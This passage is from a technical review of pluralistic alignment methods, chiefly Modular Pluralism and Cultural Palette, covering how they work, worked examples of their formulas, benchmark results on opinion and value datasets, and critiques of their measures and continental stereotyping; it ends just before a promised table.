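Distributional pluralism applies to multiple-choice questions. The large model answers once for each comment, seeing only that comment, and the system records the probability it gives each option. If $d_i$ is the distribution after comment $i$ and $w_i$ is that community's share of the population, the result is the weighted average

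$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i$$

Suppose two communities make up 60 and 40 per cent of the population. After the first community's comment, the model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of (0.8, 0.2). After the second's, it gives (0.3, 0.7). The combined probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and that of "no" is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4.

If the model had read both comments together and given one answer, it would probably have said "yes", and readers couldn't have known that two people in five were expected to disagree. The model writing a summary chooses whether to mention the minority view and how much space to give it, whereas averaging calculates the minority's share.

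The average hides who disagrees with whom, since two communities that each split 60–40 would produce the same result. It also depends on the large model more than is apparent from the formula, because each $d_i$ is the large model's own distribution after reading a comment, not the community model's distribution or a measured share of opinion. If a comment has no effect on the large model, the distribution attributed to that community will be the large model's default.

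In their experiments, Feng and colleagues gave all the communities equal weights by default. Equal weights would turn the example into (0.55, 0.45).

### The six tests

Feng and colleagues tested six large models, each in a base and a tuned version. They compared the full system with three baselines. The plain baseline is the large model on its own. The prompted baseline adds an instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives. In the third, which the paper calls a mixture of experts, the large model chooses the one adviser that seems most suitable and answers with the help of its comment. (This is routing between whole models, not the mixture of weight blocks described earlier.)

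The first test uses 3,132 situations from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values at stake in each. A separate model checks whether any sentence of an answer implies a listed value, and the score is the share of values covered. In the second test, people and GPT-4 compare pairs of answers. In the third, the large model reads a situation and a value, and judges whether the value supports the action, opposes it or could go either way. In the fourth, OpinionQA, it predicts the most common survey answer in an American group, such as Republicans or women. The fifth, MoralChoice, contains moral dilemmas. The model should put all its probability on the better action in clear cases and split it evenly between the actions in ambiguous ones. The sixth is GlobalOpinionQA.

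The table shows results for the tuned version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) on the four tests for which the paper prints exact scores for every method.

| Test | Plain | Prompted | One adviser | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values covered (%) | 19.3 | 17.0 | 13.9 | 29.0 |
| Judging by a given value (balanced accuracy, %) | 53.9 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 68.7 |
| Answering as an American group (accuracy, %) | 53.1 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
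| GlobalOpinionQA (Jensen–Shannon distance, lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

On MoralChoice, the system was on average 16.1 per cent closer to the target than the strongest baseline. Its largest gain on OpinionQA was for political party, which is consistent with its advisers having been trained on partisan media.

The coverage figures are better for ranking methods than for measuring how much an answer covers. When Feng and colleagues checked the answers with a different model, the system's score rose from 29.0 to 54.9 per cent, still well ahead of the best baseline, which scored 27.3.

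Human judges also preferred Modular Pluralism to the prompted baseline, choosing it in 62.9 per cent of pairs and the baseline in 17.1 per cent, with 20.0 per cent ties. GPT-4 chose Modular Pluralism in 46.0 per cent and the baseline in 29.5 per cent, with 24.5 per cent ties. The margins were therefore 45.8 points for the human judges and 16.5 for GPT-4. The figure caption swaps these margins, but the paper's text and the plotted bars both show the larger one for the human judges. Five people judged 100 pairs, divided among three baselines. The percentages for the prompted baseline are consistent with 22 wins, 7 ties and 6 losses. A lead this clear is unlikely to be due to chance, but 35 pairs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

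### Why would American media help to predict Japanese answers?

GlobalOpinionQA is the test that matters most for culture. The fairest comparison is between the full system and the prompted baseline, because the appendix lists the sentence telling the model which country it is from only for those two. The figures below are Jensen–Shannon distances.

| Large model | Method | US | France | Germany | Japan | India | Argentina | Nigeria | All countries |
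|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | Prompted | 0.268 | 0.306 | 0.305 | 0.354 | 0.309 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.317 |
| | Modular Pluralism | 0.217 | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.254 | 0.288 | 0.296 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | Prompted | 0.261 | 0.286 | 0.314 | 0.300 | 0.377 | 0.326 | 0.345 | 0.337 |
| | Modular Pluralism | 0.228 | 0.247 | 0.262 | 0.282 | 0.310 | 0.290 | 0.311 | 0.286 |
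| ChatGPT, base | Prompted | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.321 | 0.390 | 0.325 | 0.323 | 0.335 |
| | Modular Pluralism | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.265 | 0.283 | 0.254 | 0.268 | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| ChatGPT, tuned | Prompted | 0.389 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.403 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.365 | 0.390 |
| | Modular Pluralism | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.310 | 0.321 | 0.316 |

Over all countries, the distance falls by 14 to 19 per cent but remains large. If a country splits evenly on a question, a distance of 0.316 corresponds to a model answer between 70–30 and 95–5. Feng and colleagues calculate that the United States gained most (25.8 per cent) and Nigeria least (9.3 per cent). With the base version of Llama 2, however, the advisers made the match with Nigeria worse.

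The community models contain little information about Japan or Argentina, so something other than local knowledge must explain much of the gain there. Averaging may explain some of it by spreading probability more evenly across the answer options. Tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one option, while populations are usually divided, so almost any method that spreads the probability out will bring the models' answers closer to the population's. On OpinionQA, the system raised the entropy (spread) of tuned ChatGPT's answers from 0.40 to 0.71.

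Flattening is probably not the whole explanation. The base version's entropy hardly changed on OpinionQA (1.07 to 1.06), yet its distance on GlobalOpinionQA still fell. A baseline that gave every option the same probability would have helped separate the two effects, but none of the three did.

### Advisers for continents

In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues trained one adviser per continent on CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms drawn from online communities. With ChatGPT as the large model, these advisers did slightly worse than the ones trained on American political media on GlobalOpinionQA, whose questions were put to people around the world. The distance was 0.322 with the continental advisers, 0.316 with the American media advisers and 0.300 with a mixture of the two (lower is better). Most of GlobalOpinionQA comes from Pew's opinion polls, and texts about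 customs may not help much with those.

The mixture also covered more values than the media advisers alone (37.8 against 29.0 per cent), which suggests that variety among the advisers helps. The paper reports a larger gain on GlobalOpinionQA for Llama 2 13B (0.299 to 0.277), but its "before" figures are the same as those it gives elsewhere for the 7B version. If the "after" figures are from the 13B version, the gain should be measured from 0.286 and is less than half as large.

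The second cultural experiment tested the claim that the system can be patched. Feng and colleagues kept the six media advisers and added either the Asian or the African one. The Asian adviser reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2 per cent on average, and the African adviser reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 per cent. Results for unrelated countries held steady, so the improvement seems to have depended on the new adviser's content and not just on having a seventh comment.

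These gains are modest, perhaps partly because all advisers are weighted equally. A seventh adviser gets only one-seventh of the weight, even when the question is what Nigerians think. The other six-sevenths goes to answers that the large model gave after reading comments from American media models. Matching Nigerian answers would presumably require giving the African adviser more weight, but the method has no way to determine how much.

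### What the large model leaves out

An adviser helps only if the large model uses its comments, so Feng and colleagues checked whether each comment implied at least one sentence of the final answer. On average 51.2 per cent did, or about three of the six. Comments from the Reddit models were reflected in the answer more often than those from the news models (57.7 against 44.7 per cent), and there was no significant bias against the left or the right. About a third of the sentences in the final answers (33.8 per cent) did not follow from any comment. Those sentences may add a perspective missing from the comments, as in the case of the injured animal, but they also bring back the large model's own values.

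Weaker large models are poor at combining the advisers' text. With the 7B version of Llama 2, the advisers lowered coverage from 16.8 to 15.0 per cent, but they raised it from 17.1 to 29.4 per cent with the 13B version and from 19.3 to 36.3 per cent with the 70B version.

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, found a bigger loss when they tried the same advisers on health questions. The six comments together covered 47.8 per cent of the listed values, but the final answers of the eight tuned models covered only 15 to 25 per cent. Prompting for diverse views did better than Modular Pluralism with all eight, the reverse of the original result. For ChatGPT, prompting scored 32.2 per cent and Modular Pluralism 18.1 per cent.

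Part of this gap comes from the measure, which checks one sentence at a time and so gives longer answers more chances to score. ChatGPT's prompted answers averaged 11.6 sentences, compared with 5.2 for the summaries. Neither study's coverage scores can show which method is better without a control for length, so the length problem does not validate the original claim. Shetty and colleagues also found that the large model favoured comments in certain positions in the prompt, regardless of their content.

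A designer could skip the summary and show users the advisers' comments, which already exist as separate texts. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that a pluralistic system can still reduce its output to a single voice when it presents the result, and suggests showing users separate voices that they can contest.

### Costs and access

Feng and colleagues estimate that six advisers add 10.4 per cent to the computation needed to run a model with 405 billion weights, their stand-in for GPT-4. This leaves out the extra computation by the large model. In the distributional mode, the large model runs six times instead of once, which takes far more computation than running the advisers. In the Overton mode, it reads up to about 3,000 extra tokens (word fragments). For the steerable mode, they estimate 1.7 per cent by counting only one adviser, but in the procedure they describe, all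 six comment before the large model chooses. When the large model has only 13 billion weights, the six advisers together are more than three times its size.

The system works with closed models, as intended, but the distributional mode needs the probabilities of the answer options, which not every provider reveals. Asking the same question many times could give an estimate, but would cost more. A new adviser also needs a large body of text from the community it represents, and the communities that large models represent badly may well be those with little text online. Because the system is open to new advisers, a hateful fringe group can train one as easily as anyone else, a risk that Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

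### What later systems kept and changed

Most successors kept the three modes and dropped the trained advisers. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) instead uses comments from six personas that a language model invents for each question, such as a public health official with a duty to reduce harm. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model. It picks the six most relevant values from a list of 31 and, for each, adds a vector associated with that value to the model's activations as it writes. The table compares both with a re-run of Modular Pluralism on its original datasets, using Llama 2 13B.

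| | Modular Pluralism, re-run | Invented personas | Steered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values covered (%) | 22.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Steerable accuracy (%) | 34.5 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| Distance from the target distribution (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The re-run's coverage is well below the 29.4 per cent that Feng and colleagues reported for the same large model. Compared with that original figure, the successors have almost no lead in coverage. Zhong and colleagues also used newer models than Mistral-7B to generate their personas and comments, which may account for some of their gain.

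Shetty and colleagues made a fairer comparison by prompting Mistral-7B, the model behind the original advisers, to play different roles. Six role-playing copies covered 44.2 per cent of the values in health questions and ten covered 49.4 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for the trained advisers. So training on community texts added little beyond what prompting could achieve, at least for these advisers and this subject.

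The averaging step has held up better in later tests. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the GlobalOpinionQA test with four newer models. Modular Pluralism produced a lower distance than a prompt that named the country on three of them (0.337 against 0.408 for Qwen3-14B, for example) and a slightly higher one on Mistral-7B (0.329 against 0.322). Their own method, which divides a country into demographic groups, generates several perspectives within each group and averages the resulting distributions, lowered the distance further, to between 0.267 and 0.287.

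Wu and colleagues also compared ways of weighting the groups. Equal weights did slightly better than weights based on each group's share of the population, even though distributional pluralism aims to match the population. They found larger errors for the groups with more weight, which helps explain the result. This also suggests that averaging helps more by cancelling errors and softening overconfident answers than by accurately representing which groups hold which views.

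*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses a single small model, with three billion weights, to produce all the views itself. That model scored 46.7 for covering listed perspectives, while Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3-14B as the large model, and a prompted GPT-5.4 both scored 39.2. The small model had an advantage because its training data came from the same source as the test. On an outside benchmark, Modular Pluralism scored 0.389, ahead of the small model (0.359) but behind GPT-5.4 (0.441). The advisers may therefore help a mid-sized model catch up with a much stronger one, but these results do not show that they would help the stronger one.

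Single models have not achieved the aim of the first mode either. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* reports a study with 1,209 participants chosen to represent the United States. The eight models tested averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means covering every viewpoint.

Work on culture adopted Modular Pluralism's division of labour more than its American community models. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) cites Modular Pluralism as an inspiration for a group of agents that adapts its replies to the user's culture. *Cultural Palette*, which uses Modular Pluralism as a baseline, builds its system around continental experts.

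## Cultural Palette: five continental experts and a merged arbiter

Feng and colleagues tried continental advisers only as a side experiment, but in *Cultural Palette*, Jiahao Yuan and three colleagues organized a whole system by continent. They trained one expert model each for Africa, America (North and South together), Asia, Europe and Oceania. Each expert drafts an answer to a question. A sixth model, the meta-agent, made by merging the five experts, then reads the drafts and writes the final answer.

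The main attraction of using five continental experts is that they cover almost everyone. A system with thirty national experts would have none for a user in a thirty-first country. Yuan and colleagues hope that a suitable blend of the five can represent a country without further training. The name Cultural Palette comes from this idea, with the continents as primary colours and each country as a mixture of them.

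### Questions from people, answers from GPT-4o

The questions come from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' collection of conversations between people and language models. Yuan and colleagues' new dataset uses 7,805 of the participants' questions but none of their ratings of the models' replies.

GPT-4o wrote everything else. It first answered each question as a specialist on one continent. It then criticised the answer, checking that it gave prominence to that continent's perspective and included nothing from other continents. Finally, it rewrote the answer to address the criticism. The criticism and rewriting could run for up to three rounds. Across the five continents, this produced 39,025 question-answer pairs. One round for every pair would have required 117,075 GPT-4o outputs, and three rounds would have required 273,175.

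The criticism step uses Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. The table explains each dimension and summarises the published prompt's instructions to GPT-4o about what to look for.

| Dimension | What it compares | What GPT-4o had to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | How far people accept unequal power | A balance between leaders, such as village chiefs, and the community |
| Individualism or collectivism | Whether people act mainly as individuals or as members of a group | Collective well-being and community decisions |
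| Masculinity or femininity | Competition and achievement against care and cooperation | Care, cooperation and harmony ahead of competition |
| Uncertainty avoidance | How uneasy people are when they cannot predict what will happen | Oceania's adaptability, with respect for tradition |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | Planning for the future against keeping to tradition and the present | A balance between preserving traditions and adapting quickly |
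| Indulgence or restraint | How freely people follow their desires | The expressive, celebratory side of Oceanian cultures |

Hofstede's dimensions are scales, and a society can be at either end, but several of these instructions ask for only one. Two of them name Oceania, so this may be the Oceanian version of a prompt that the researchers adapted for each continent. If they used the same wording for Europe, it would have pushed GPT-4o's European answers towards community and harmony, regardless of what Europeans think. Even for Oceania, the instructions fit a Pacific village better than Sydney or Auckland, where far more people live.

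Starting from PRISM avoids the overlap between training and test questions that can affect systems built on the World Values Survey. PRISM's questions are also closer to real use than multiple-choice items, because they are ordinary things people ask chatbots.

To check that the dataset captures distinct cultures, Yuan and colleagues converted the texts into vectors and plotted them. The original PRISM texts from different continents overlapped heavily, while the new answers formed a separate cluster for each continent. But the prompts alone would produce this pattern. The paper's sample answers to "What is the cutest animal in the world?" are the quokka for Oceania, the meerkat for Africa, the panda for Asia and the European rabbit for Europe, and each names its region in the opening words. Texts like these are easy to tell apart even if they misrepresent people's values. (The American answer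 suggests the koala, which is Australian.) Removing the place names and local animals before plotting would have been a harder test, though it still could not show that the answers represented each culture accurately.

### Training an expert to prefer its own continent

The researchers trained five experts, one per continent, from each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For the African expert, the preferred reply to a question is the African answer, and the rejected replies are the answers for the other four continents.

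Training a model only to imitate the African answers would also make the rejected answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) found this effect in *ORPO* when they fine-tuned a small model on the preferred replies from a set of comparisons. Both kinds of reply are fluent answers to the same prompt, and imitation alone doesn't penalise the rejected one. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds that penalty.

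ORPO first measures how likely the model is to write a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. Longer replies would always look less likely if the method multiplied the probabilities of all their tokens, so it averages the logarithms instead:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens, and $y_t$ is the token in position $t$. For a three-token reply with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, $P$ is the cube root of 0.2, or about 0.58. The odds of the reply are $P/(1-P)$. With $y_w$ as the preferred reply and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss that training tries to reduce is

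$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely. The second term compares the odds of the two replies. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so this term is close to zero when the preferred reply has much higher odds and grows when the rejected reply has higher odds. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

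Suppose the African expert gives the African answer a $P$ of 0.6 and the Asian answer 0.3. The first term is 0.51. The odds are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5, so the comparison contributes 0.25 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would contribute 1.50. Hong and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the comparison has a small effect and the training is mostly imitation.

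(*Cultural Palette* prints this loss with a ratio of plain probabilities, which would be 2 in the example. The researchers report using ORPO at its default settings through existing training software, so the experts probably learned from the odds version.)

ORPO needs less compute than DPO, the method described earlier that also learns from pairs of replies. DPO needs a separate round of supervised fine-tuning first, and then a frozen copy of the model to compare against. ORPO trains in one stage with only one model, which matters for a team that has to train ten experts.

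It is less certain what the experts learn from these comparisons. The African and European answers to a question about caring for elderly parents might agree on nearly everything. ORPO still rewards the African expert for making the African answer more likely than the European one, which the expert can do only by relying on whatever differs between them. That could be a real difference in values or just the phrase "in many African cultures". The rejected replies are also the ones that the other four experts are learning to prefer, whereas in preference training they are usually bad replies.

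### Merging the experts with a gate

The main parts of each layer in these models are a self-attention block, which lets each token draw on information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token's vector separately. To build the meta-agent, Yuan and colleagues take one base model and replace each feed-forward block with five, one from each expert. Everything else comes from the base model, so the meta-agent doesn't include anything the experts learned in their self-attention weights.

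The researchers built it with MergeKit, an open-source toolkit that Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues describe in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024). One of its scripts turns several ordinary models into a mixture of experts without training the gate. The user supplies some text for each expert, and the script sets the gate's weights from the model's internal representation of that text. For the meta-agent, the texts are the names of the continents. When a prompt arrives, the gate compares the prompt's representation with each of the five stored ones and produces five scores, $z_1$ to $z_5$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

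$$g_k(P)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{z_j}},\qquad \text{output}(P)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}g_k(P)\,E_k(P)$$

If the scores are 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 1, which sum to 13.76. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.54, 0.20, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.07. If the five experts then produce 3, 1, 1, 0 and −2 for one number in the output vector, the gate's weighted sum is 1.78, while a plain average would be 0.6. The first expert has the most influence, but the others still affect the result.

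The formula in *Cultural Palette* has $G(P)$ where the formula above has $g_k(P)$. Without the index $k$, every expert is multiplied by the same factor, so the gate could not favour any of them. This is almost certainly a notation error, because the surrounding text describes a weighted sum that activates the relevant experts.

A more serious doubt is whether the gate chooses suitable weights. It measures how closely the prompt resembles the name of each continent inside the base model, so it responds to the prompt's topic. It was not trained to find the weights that best reproduce Kenyan or Bolivian opinions. The gate may well work as intended for a prompt about Kenya, which should resemble "Africa". But the meta-agent's prompt also contains five drafts, each labelled with its continent, so the five scores could be similar and the result close to a plain average. Publishing the gate's weights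 for a few hundred prompts would show whether this happens.

The gate combines the experts' outputs, so all five feed-forward blocks have to run. *Merging Multi-Task Models via Weight-Ensembling Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a similar method that combines the experts' weights instead. A router sets how much of each expert's change to add to the shared base weights, and the network then runs once with the result. *Efficient and Effective Weight-Ensembling Mixture of Experts for Multi-Task Model Merging* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) restricts this to the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes most and merges the rest permanently.

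Averaging the experts' outputs can give a different answer from averaging their weights. Suppose two tiny experts multiply their input by 1 and −1 respectively, then replace negative results with zero. For an input of 1, they output 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Their weights average 0, so the merged model outputs 0.

Keeping the blocks separate also makes the meta-agent much bigger. Based on the published dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward blocks hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights, so five sets of them bring the total to roughly 31 billion. A jointly fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights therefore has a size disadvantage compared with the meta-agent.

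### Two merges that are the same for every user

Yuan and colleagues compared their gate with TIES merging and Model Stock, two methods that produce a single model of the original size. Both start from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight of the base model.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, tried to stop these changes from cancelling one another. Their method first trims each expert's changes, by default keeping the largest 20 per cent and resetting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and chooses the direction with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose the five experts changed a weight by +0.6, +0.3, −0.4, −0.2 and +0.01, and trimming removes the +0.01. The positive changes add up to 0.9 and the negative ones to 0.6, so the merged change is the average of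 +0.6 and +0.3, or +0.45. A plain average of all five would have been only +0.06.

TIES therefore keeps strong changes that averaging would weaken, but discards those that go against the chosen direction. A single weight does not represent a cultural value, so discarding two continents' changes to it does not mean outvoting them on values. The loss of accuracy can still be large. In tests by Yadav and colleagues on a small language model, TIES scored 73.9 on average, compared with 82.8 for separately fine-tuned models and 83.6 for one model trained on all the tasks together. They also found that conflicts of direction became more common as the number of models grew.

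Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, use the angle between the experts' changes. If two experts moved the weights of a layer in similar directions, the merged layer stays near their average. If they moved in very different directions, it goes back towards the base model. For two experts at an angle $\theta$, the share given to their average is

$$t=\frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}$$

and the base model gets the remaining $1-t$. At 60 degrees, two-thirds of the merged layer comes from the average and one-third from the base. At 90 degrees, the experts' training disappears and only the base is left.

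This rule makes sense for the models that Jang and colleagues studied, which were image classifiers trained on the same data with different random seeds. Differences between those models were noise, and moving closer to their common centre improved accuracy. Cultural experts, however, differ by design. If the African and European experts had learned completely unrelated things, Model Stock would discard what each had learned as if it were noise.

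Neither method can weight the African expert more heavily for a Kenyan user than for a Dutch one. This is the best argument for a gate, provided it selects the right experts. However, a jointly trained model can also adapt when the prompt includes the user's country.

### Seven generations for one answer

The system answers a question paired with a country in three stages. First, each of the five experts chooses an answer and justifies it from its own continent's perspective. Second, the meta-agent condenses the five drafts into a description of the country's "unique cultural attributes". Third, the meta-agent uses that description to choose the single most appropriate option. Each answer therefore takes seven generations, the same number Modular Pluralism needs to write an Overton answer. The experts can write their drafts in parallel, but the summary and the final choice have to follow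 in sequence.

The New Zealand example given earlier, in which the experts split evenly over freedom and equality, shows how this works.

The African draft favored equality, citing the value that many African cultures place on community and collective well-being. The Asian draft also favored equality, citing New Zealand's multicultural society and the importance of harmony. The American draft favored freedom on the basis of individual rights. The Oceanian draft also favored freedom, but weighed it against *manaakitanga*, a Māori term for respect and care for others. The European draft did not choose, on the grounds that New Zealand's Māori and European heritage values both equality and freedom.

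A majority vote would not have helped. In the second stage, the meta-agent's output described New Zealand in terms of collective well-being, freedom and multiculturalism. It grouped Pacific Islanders with Africans and Asians as people who put the community first, even though the answer in the Oceanian draft was freedom. It then emphasized that draft's case for freedom and added the argument that individual freedom itself promotes social cohesion, and the final stage returned "freedom".

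The system got the right answer by giving the local expert more weight than the others, which seems sensible. The contribution of the other four is less clear. The instruction to discuss New Zealand "from an African perspective" could mean describing what Africans think of New Zealand or what African values imply for the question, but the African draft only described Africa.

In the paper's other worked examples, all five experts chose the same option. They agreed that unemployment is a very big problem in Kenya, that Russian men and women have about equal influence over household finances, and that New Zealanders thought the World Health Organization had handled the coronavirus somewhat well. All three answers matched the most common survey answer, and the experts differed mainly in their justifications. For example, the European draft on Russia credits European-inspired movments for gender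 equality, while the African draft mentions a general shift in gender roles. A single model that knew a little about each country could have given the same answers with one generation instead of seven.

Yuan and colleagues say the main limitation of their system is the extra computation it needs, and they hope to train a smaller model to imitate the system. If that worked, the separate experts would have produced training data for what would again be a single model.

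### Are continents sensible building blocks?

*Cultural Palette* justifies its use of continents by claiming that geography has shaped culture along continental lines. It cites two works for this claim, a textbook on cultural geography and an article about a research centre that studies early human expansions. Neither subject is an obvious guide to current attitudes to household finances.

Continents group some very different societies together. Asia includes both Jordan and Japan, and Yuan and colleagues also place Russia there, although most Russians live in Europe. America includes both the United States and Bolivia. The Oceanian expert has to represent Pacific islanders as well as Australians and New Zealanders, who are the only Oceanians in the system's main test. An alternative is the Inglehart–Welzel map, described earlier, which groups Australia and New Zealand with Britain, Canada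 and the United States because their people give similar answers to surveys.

One reply to this objection is that the experts work like paints on a palette. Yellow is useful to a painter even if nothing in the scene is pure yellow. Likewise, the continental experts could describe real cultures inaccurately and still be useful when combined, as long as the right mixture exists and the system can find it.

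Both conditions are hard to meet. A weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest of the values being averaged. If the five experts put support for freedom between 35 and 65 per cent, no set of weights will produce the 71 per cent that the World Values Survey recorded in Nigeria. The meta-agent can go somewhat beyond this limit, because its later layers transform the mixed outputs and the base model has its own knowledge of Nigeria, but the base model would then be supplying what the experts were meant to supply.

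Finding the right mixture is also hard. On freedom and equality, the Nigerian sample looked much like the American one, so a good blend for Nigeria might need a lot of the American expert. The gate can't detect this, because it responds to how closely a prompt resembles the name of a continent. It will tend to treat Nigeria as African even on questions where Nigerians agree with Americans.

A direct test would change only how countries are grouped. Researchers could train five experts on the zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map and another five on countries grouped at random. If the random groups did equally well, the benefit would come from having several drafts rather than from grouping countries by continent.

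### Can GPT-4o speak for a continent?

The whole system depends on how GPT-4o portrays each continent. GPT-4o wrote, criticised and revised the answers used to train the five experts, and the meta-agent reuses the experts' weights. The six models are therefore not independent, and an error in GPT-4o's portrayal can appear both in the experts' drafts and in the meta-agent that judges them.

GPT-4o does capture some differences in values. In tests by Tao and colleagues, naming the country brought its answers much closer to Jordan's, though it made the match with Finland worse. A continent is also harder to represent than a country. No survey of the average Asian exists to check the model's answers against, and such a person probably wouldn't represent anybody.

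The freedom-or-equality question is one of the few places where the portrait can be compared with data. The African expert wrote that equality is deeply rooted in African cultures and that individual freedom matters less than the well-being of the community. But in Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, a large majority of respondents chose freedom. One question in one country cannot show that the portrait is wrong in general, and people elsewhere in Africa may well answer differently. Still, this is the kind of mistake to expect from a model trained on a lot of text about African communal values and few African survey answers.

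The instructions make such mistakes more likely by requiring GPT-4o to emphasise what is unique to each continent and avoid any overlap with others. Accurate answers for Nigeria and the United States would overlap on this question, because most people in both samples chose freedom, but the pipeline has GPT-4o edit out such agreement. ORPO then trains each expert to prefer its own continent's version over the rest. Both steps reward contrast between continents without rewarding accuracy about the people concerned.

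Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reinforcing stereotypes and rely on review by several agents to reduce it. The second-stage prompt also tells the meta-agent to avoid bias and stereotypes. But a model can avoid only the stereotypes it can detect, and the meta-agent learned what Africans think from the same answers it is supposed to check. People from each continent would be better able to recognise stereotypes. Even a few dozen of them could read a sample of the 39,025 answers, with the continent's name removed, and mark those that matched their own views.

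## Cultural Palette: what the 18-country test shows

Yuan and colleagues compared their system's answers with answers written by GPT-4o and with survey results from 18 countries. Only the survey comparison uses what people from those countries said, so it is the main evidence for the system.

### Matching GPT-4o's answers

The first test is meant to compare ways of training and merging models. It uses questions kept out of training, each with GPT-4o's answer for every continent. A natural language inference model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another, scores how well a tested model's answer agrees with GPT-4o's answer for the same continent.

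With Llama 3.1 8B, the merged model scored 71.86 for Asia and 71.05 for Africa. A jointly fine-tuned model scored between 67.63 and 69.57, depending on the continent. Model Stock scored in the same range (68.69 for Europe and 68.79 for Asia), and prompting scored much lower (59.58 for Africa and 63.27 for America). With Qwen2.5 7B, the merged model scored between 77.88 and 79.49, 1.5 to 3 per cent better than joint fine-tuning.

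These results are evidence that the merged model learned GPT-4o's description of each continent well enough to reproduce it on new questions, and did so better than a single jointly trained model. This gives some support for keeping experts separate, although the merged model is also about four times as large. The test doesn't measure whether GPT-4o's descriptions are accurate. If GPT-4o exaggerates how communal African values are, the model that best copies the exaggeration gets the highest score.

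The scale is also hard to interpret. One of the paper's examples asks what happens after we die. The two American answers agree on almost everything: both mention a religious afterlife, reincarnation and the secular view that consciousness ends. They score 0.7557. The two European answers share little beyond the Christian heaven and hell. One goes on to Islam and reincarnation, while the other goes on to Valhalla and the Greek underworld. They still score 0.7085. So a large difference in content costs less than five points, and the merged model's lead over joint fine-tuning is only a few points. (Very few living Europeans expect to go to Valhalla, but nothing in this test penalises a model for mentioning it.)

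### Matching survey answers

The second test uses GlobalOpinionQA. Yuan and colleagues chose four countries each from America, Europe, Asia and Africa, and two from Oceania. For each question, they compared the probabilities a system assigns to the answer options with each country's survey answers. A perfect match scores 100. The table shows the average scores over the 18 countries.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
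|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 63.76 | 61.18 |
| Prompting | 66.43 | 61.58 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 67.37 | 66.43 (unreliable, as explained below) |
| Routing to one expert | 72.94 | 69.25 |
| Modular Pluralism | 73.82 | 69.51 |
| Cultural Palette | 75.90 | 73.64 |

The system has the best average on both models. It leads Modular Pluralism by 2.08 points on Llama and 4.13 on Qwen. (The paper's figures of 2.82 and 5.94 per cent are relative improvements.) Both versions also scored higher than GPT-4o, which wrote all the training answers and scored 71.88. This is possible because the score depends on how a model spreads its probability over the options as well as on its information about a country.

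The meaning of a score of 75.90 depends on the formula. *Cultural Palette* calls its measure a Jensen–Shannon distance but prints the formula for the divergence. The scores make more sense as 100 times one minus the distance. If they were based on the divergence with natural logarithms, a model that answers 95–5 where a country is evenly split would score 86, higher than any system scored for any country in the test. Using the distance also puts Modular Pluralism's score close to the 71.4 (a distance of 0.286) that Feng and colleagues reported for it on an older Llama model. Later work such as *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which trains reward models to reflect particular countries, also uses one minus the distance.

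On that reading, we can translate the averages into answers to one imaginary question on which a country is split 50–50. The plain Llama model's average of 63.76 corresponds to an answer of about 94–6, Modular Pluralism's to about 84–16, and Cultural Palette's to about 82–18. Most of the improvement therefore comes from moving from a plain model to either multi-model system, and the difference between those two is small.

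### How well would a flat guess do?

As with Modular Pluralism, part of the gain may come from flattening overconfident answers. The results table again has no baseline that gives every option the same probability, but three of the paper's examples include the full distributions from both the system and the survey. The last two columns of the table below show the results of applying the distance formula, with natural logarithms, to those examples.

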